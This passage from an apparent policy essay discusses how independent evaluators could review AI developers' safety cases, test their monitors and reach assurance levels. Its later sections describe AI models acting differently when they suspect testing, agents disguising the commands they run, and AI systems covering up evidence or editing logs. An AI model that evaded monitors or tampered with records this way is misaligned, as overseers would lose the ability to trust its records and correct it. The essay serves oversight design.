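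Waiting for voluntary work to mature lets developers decide when it has. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. SecureBio's terms with Anthropic don't meet the first condition, and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't seem to meet the second. OpenAI's agreements fell short of its chief executive's promise within about two months. AI is also advancing quickly, so voluntary work may produce good standards only after the decisions that needed them have been made.

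These positions conflict less than they appear to. A law could guarantee evaluators access and introduce a levy before it gave anyone the power to block a decision. Evaluators would then have time to hire people and find out which tests work, and developers could no longer set the terms. The power to block could be added later for a short list of dangerous changes.

### An evaluator that can only refuse or ask for more

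In this narrower design, the developer has to prove that a change is safe enough. It submits a safety case, and the evaluator may refuse it or ask for more. The evaluator doesn't design the safeguards, recommend an alternative or certify that the system is safe.

American drug trials already work somewhat like this. A company that wants to test a new drug in people sends its evidence to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can also halt a trial later. Trials usually start with a few people and expand as evidence accumulates. An AI developer could likewise begin with agents that change unimportant software, then ask permission to let them work on the systems that train or monitor models.

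Reviewing a safety case takes fewer people than building one. The developer has to create the safeguards, design and run the tests, collect the records and support every step of the argument. The reviewer can concentrate on the steps that matter most and can reject the case over one serious flaw.

Reviewers also have an advantage because refuting a claim can take far fewer tests than supporting it. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches 99% of harmful code changes. A reviewer writes 50 harmful changes, and the monitor misses three. If the claim were true, three or more misses would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so the reviewer has good grounds to reject it. But if the monitor catches all 50, the true miss rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting the 99% figure would take hundreds of tests, which the developer can run.

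A team of six for each of five developers, plus ten shared specialists, would make 40 assessors. At the OCC's ratio of examiners to total staff, the whole body would have about 61 staff and cost about $21 million a year. It would be only slightly larger than METR, and would cost less per year than METR would spend if it spread its recent $71 million over three years.

The smaller staff has a drawback, because a body that finds no flaw hasn't shown that none exists. Companies and the public would probably treat "no objection" as approval anyway. Kirk describes the same ambiguity in banking. A bank under a formal order may submit thousands of pages of plans that regulators may neither approve nor object to, and the two sides can later disagree about what the bank was supposed to do.

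The developer also chooses the evidence. It could test a monitor in ten ways and submit only the three best results, all of them true. The evaluator could limit this by requiring the developer to register its tests in advance, report all the results and let the evaluator repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This rule would be powerful in a refusal-only design, because missing evidence would count against the developer instead of only being listed as a limitation in a report.

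Waiting for an evaluator's decision could be expensive for a developer. Anthropic's revenue is about $186 million a day. If a change in autonomy were worth only 1% of that, each day's delay would cost the company nearly $2 million, and its executives would soon be lobbying ministers. That pressure might lead the evaluator to accept weak evidence. But an evaluator can also be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame it for a disaster it allowed than for benefits it delayed. Clear deadlines would help with both problems. For the most dangerous changes, the old limits should stay in place if the evaluator misses its deadline, and its fees should be high enough that this rarely happens.

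Models that behave differently when tested are a more fundamental problem. GPT-6 Astra so often suspected it was being tested that Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour. A safety case that relies on a model's good intentions would therefore be weak even if the developer reported every result honestly.

The evaluator could instead ask the developer to show that its safeguards would work if the model tried to cause harm. Testers can play the part of a hostile agent, as METR staff did when they tested the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. The result doesn't depend on how the model happens to behave during the test, but the testers need to be as good as the model at finding ways around the safeguards, which becomes harder to guarantee as models improve.

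### How much access each level of confidence needs

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can give. For each level, the table summarises the access needed, what the audit would still miss, and the estimated cost, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
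| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Full safety cases, samples of training records, compute records, incident reports, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
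| 3. High | Years | The inner workings of all models, all relevant staff and decisions, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

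In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be possible by mid-year, and thought the third and fourth might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closest to the second level. METR has broad access to staff and internal systems, but the third level would require authority to examine anything, and Anthropic excludes model architecture. Apollo's work at OpenAI has some features of the second level, including access to training data and monitoring records, but its scope is too narrow to support a conclusion about the whole company.

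The cost estimates for the higher levels look low for binding decisions. The 24 assessors per developer in the main staffing estimate would cost $8.4 million a year, not counting support staff. The fourth level would also need several independent teams and special hardware, so it would surely cost more than the third.

The level an evaluator needs depends on the answer it wants to give. The first level can be enough to refuse, because a serious flaw is grounds for refusal even if the evaluator had only three weeks to test. The evaluator would need at least the second level, including proof that the system it tested is the one the company will use, to let agents change a developer's code without human review. It would need something close to the third level to let agents alter the software that trains or monitors other models, since only continuous monitoring would reveal in time that it should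 withdraw permission.

The second level also assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. But an honest company could unknowingly pass on false records, because autonomous agents can disguise the commands they run, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure. An evaluator would have to check that agents couldn't edit a developer's logs before relying on those logs to grant the agents more freedom.
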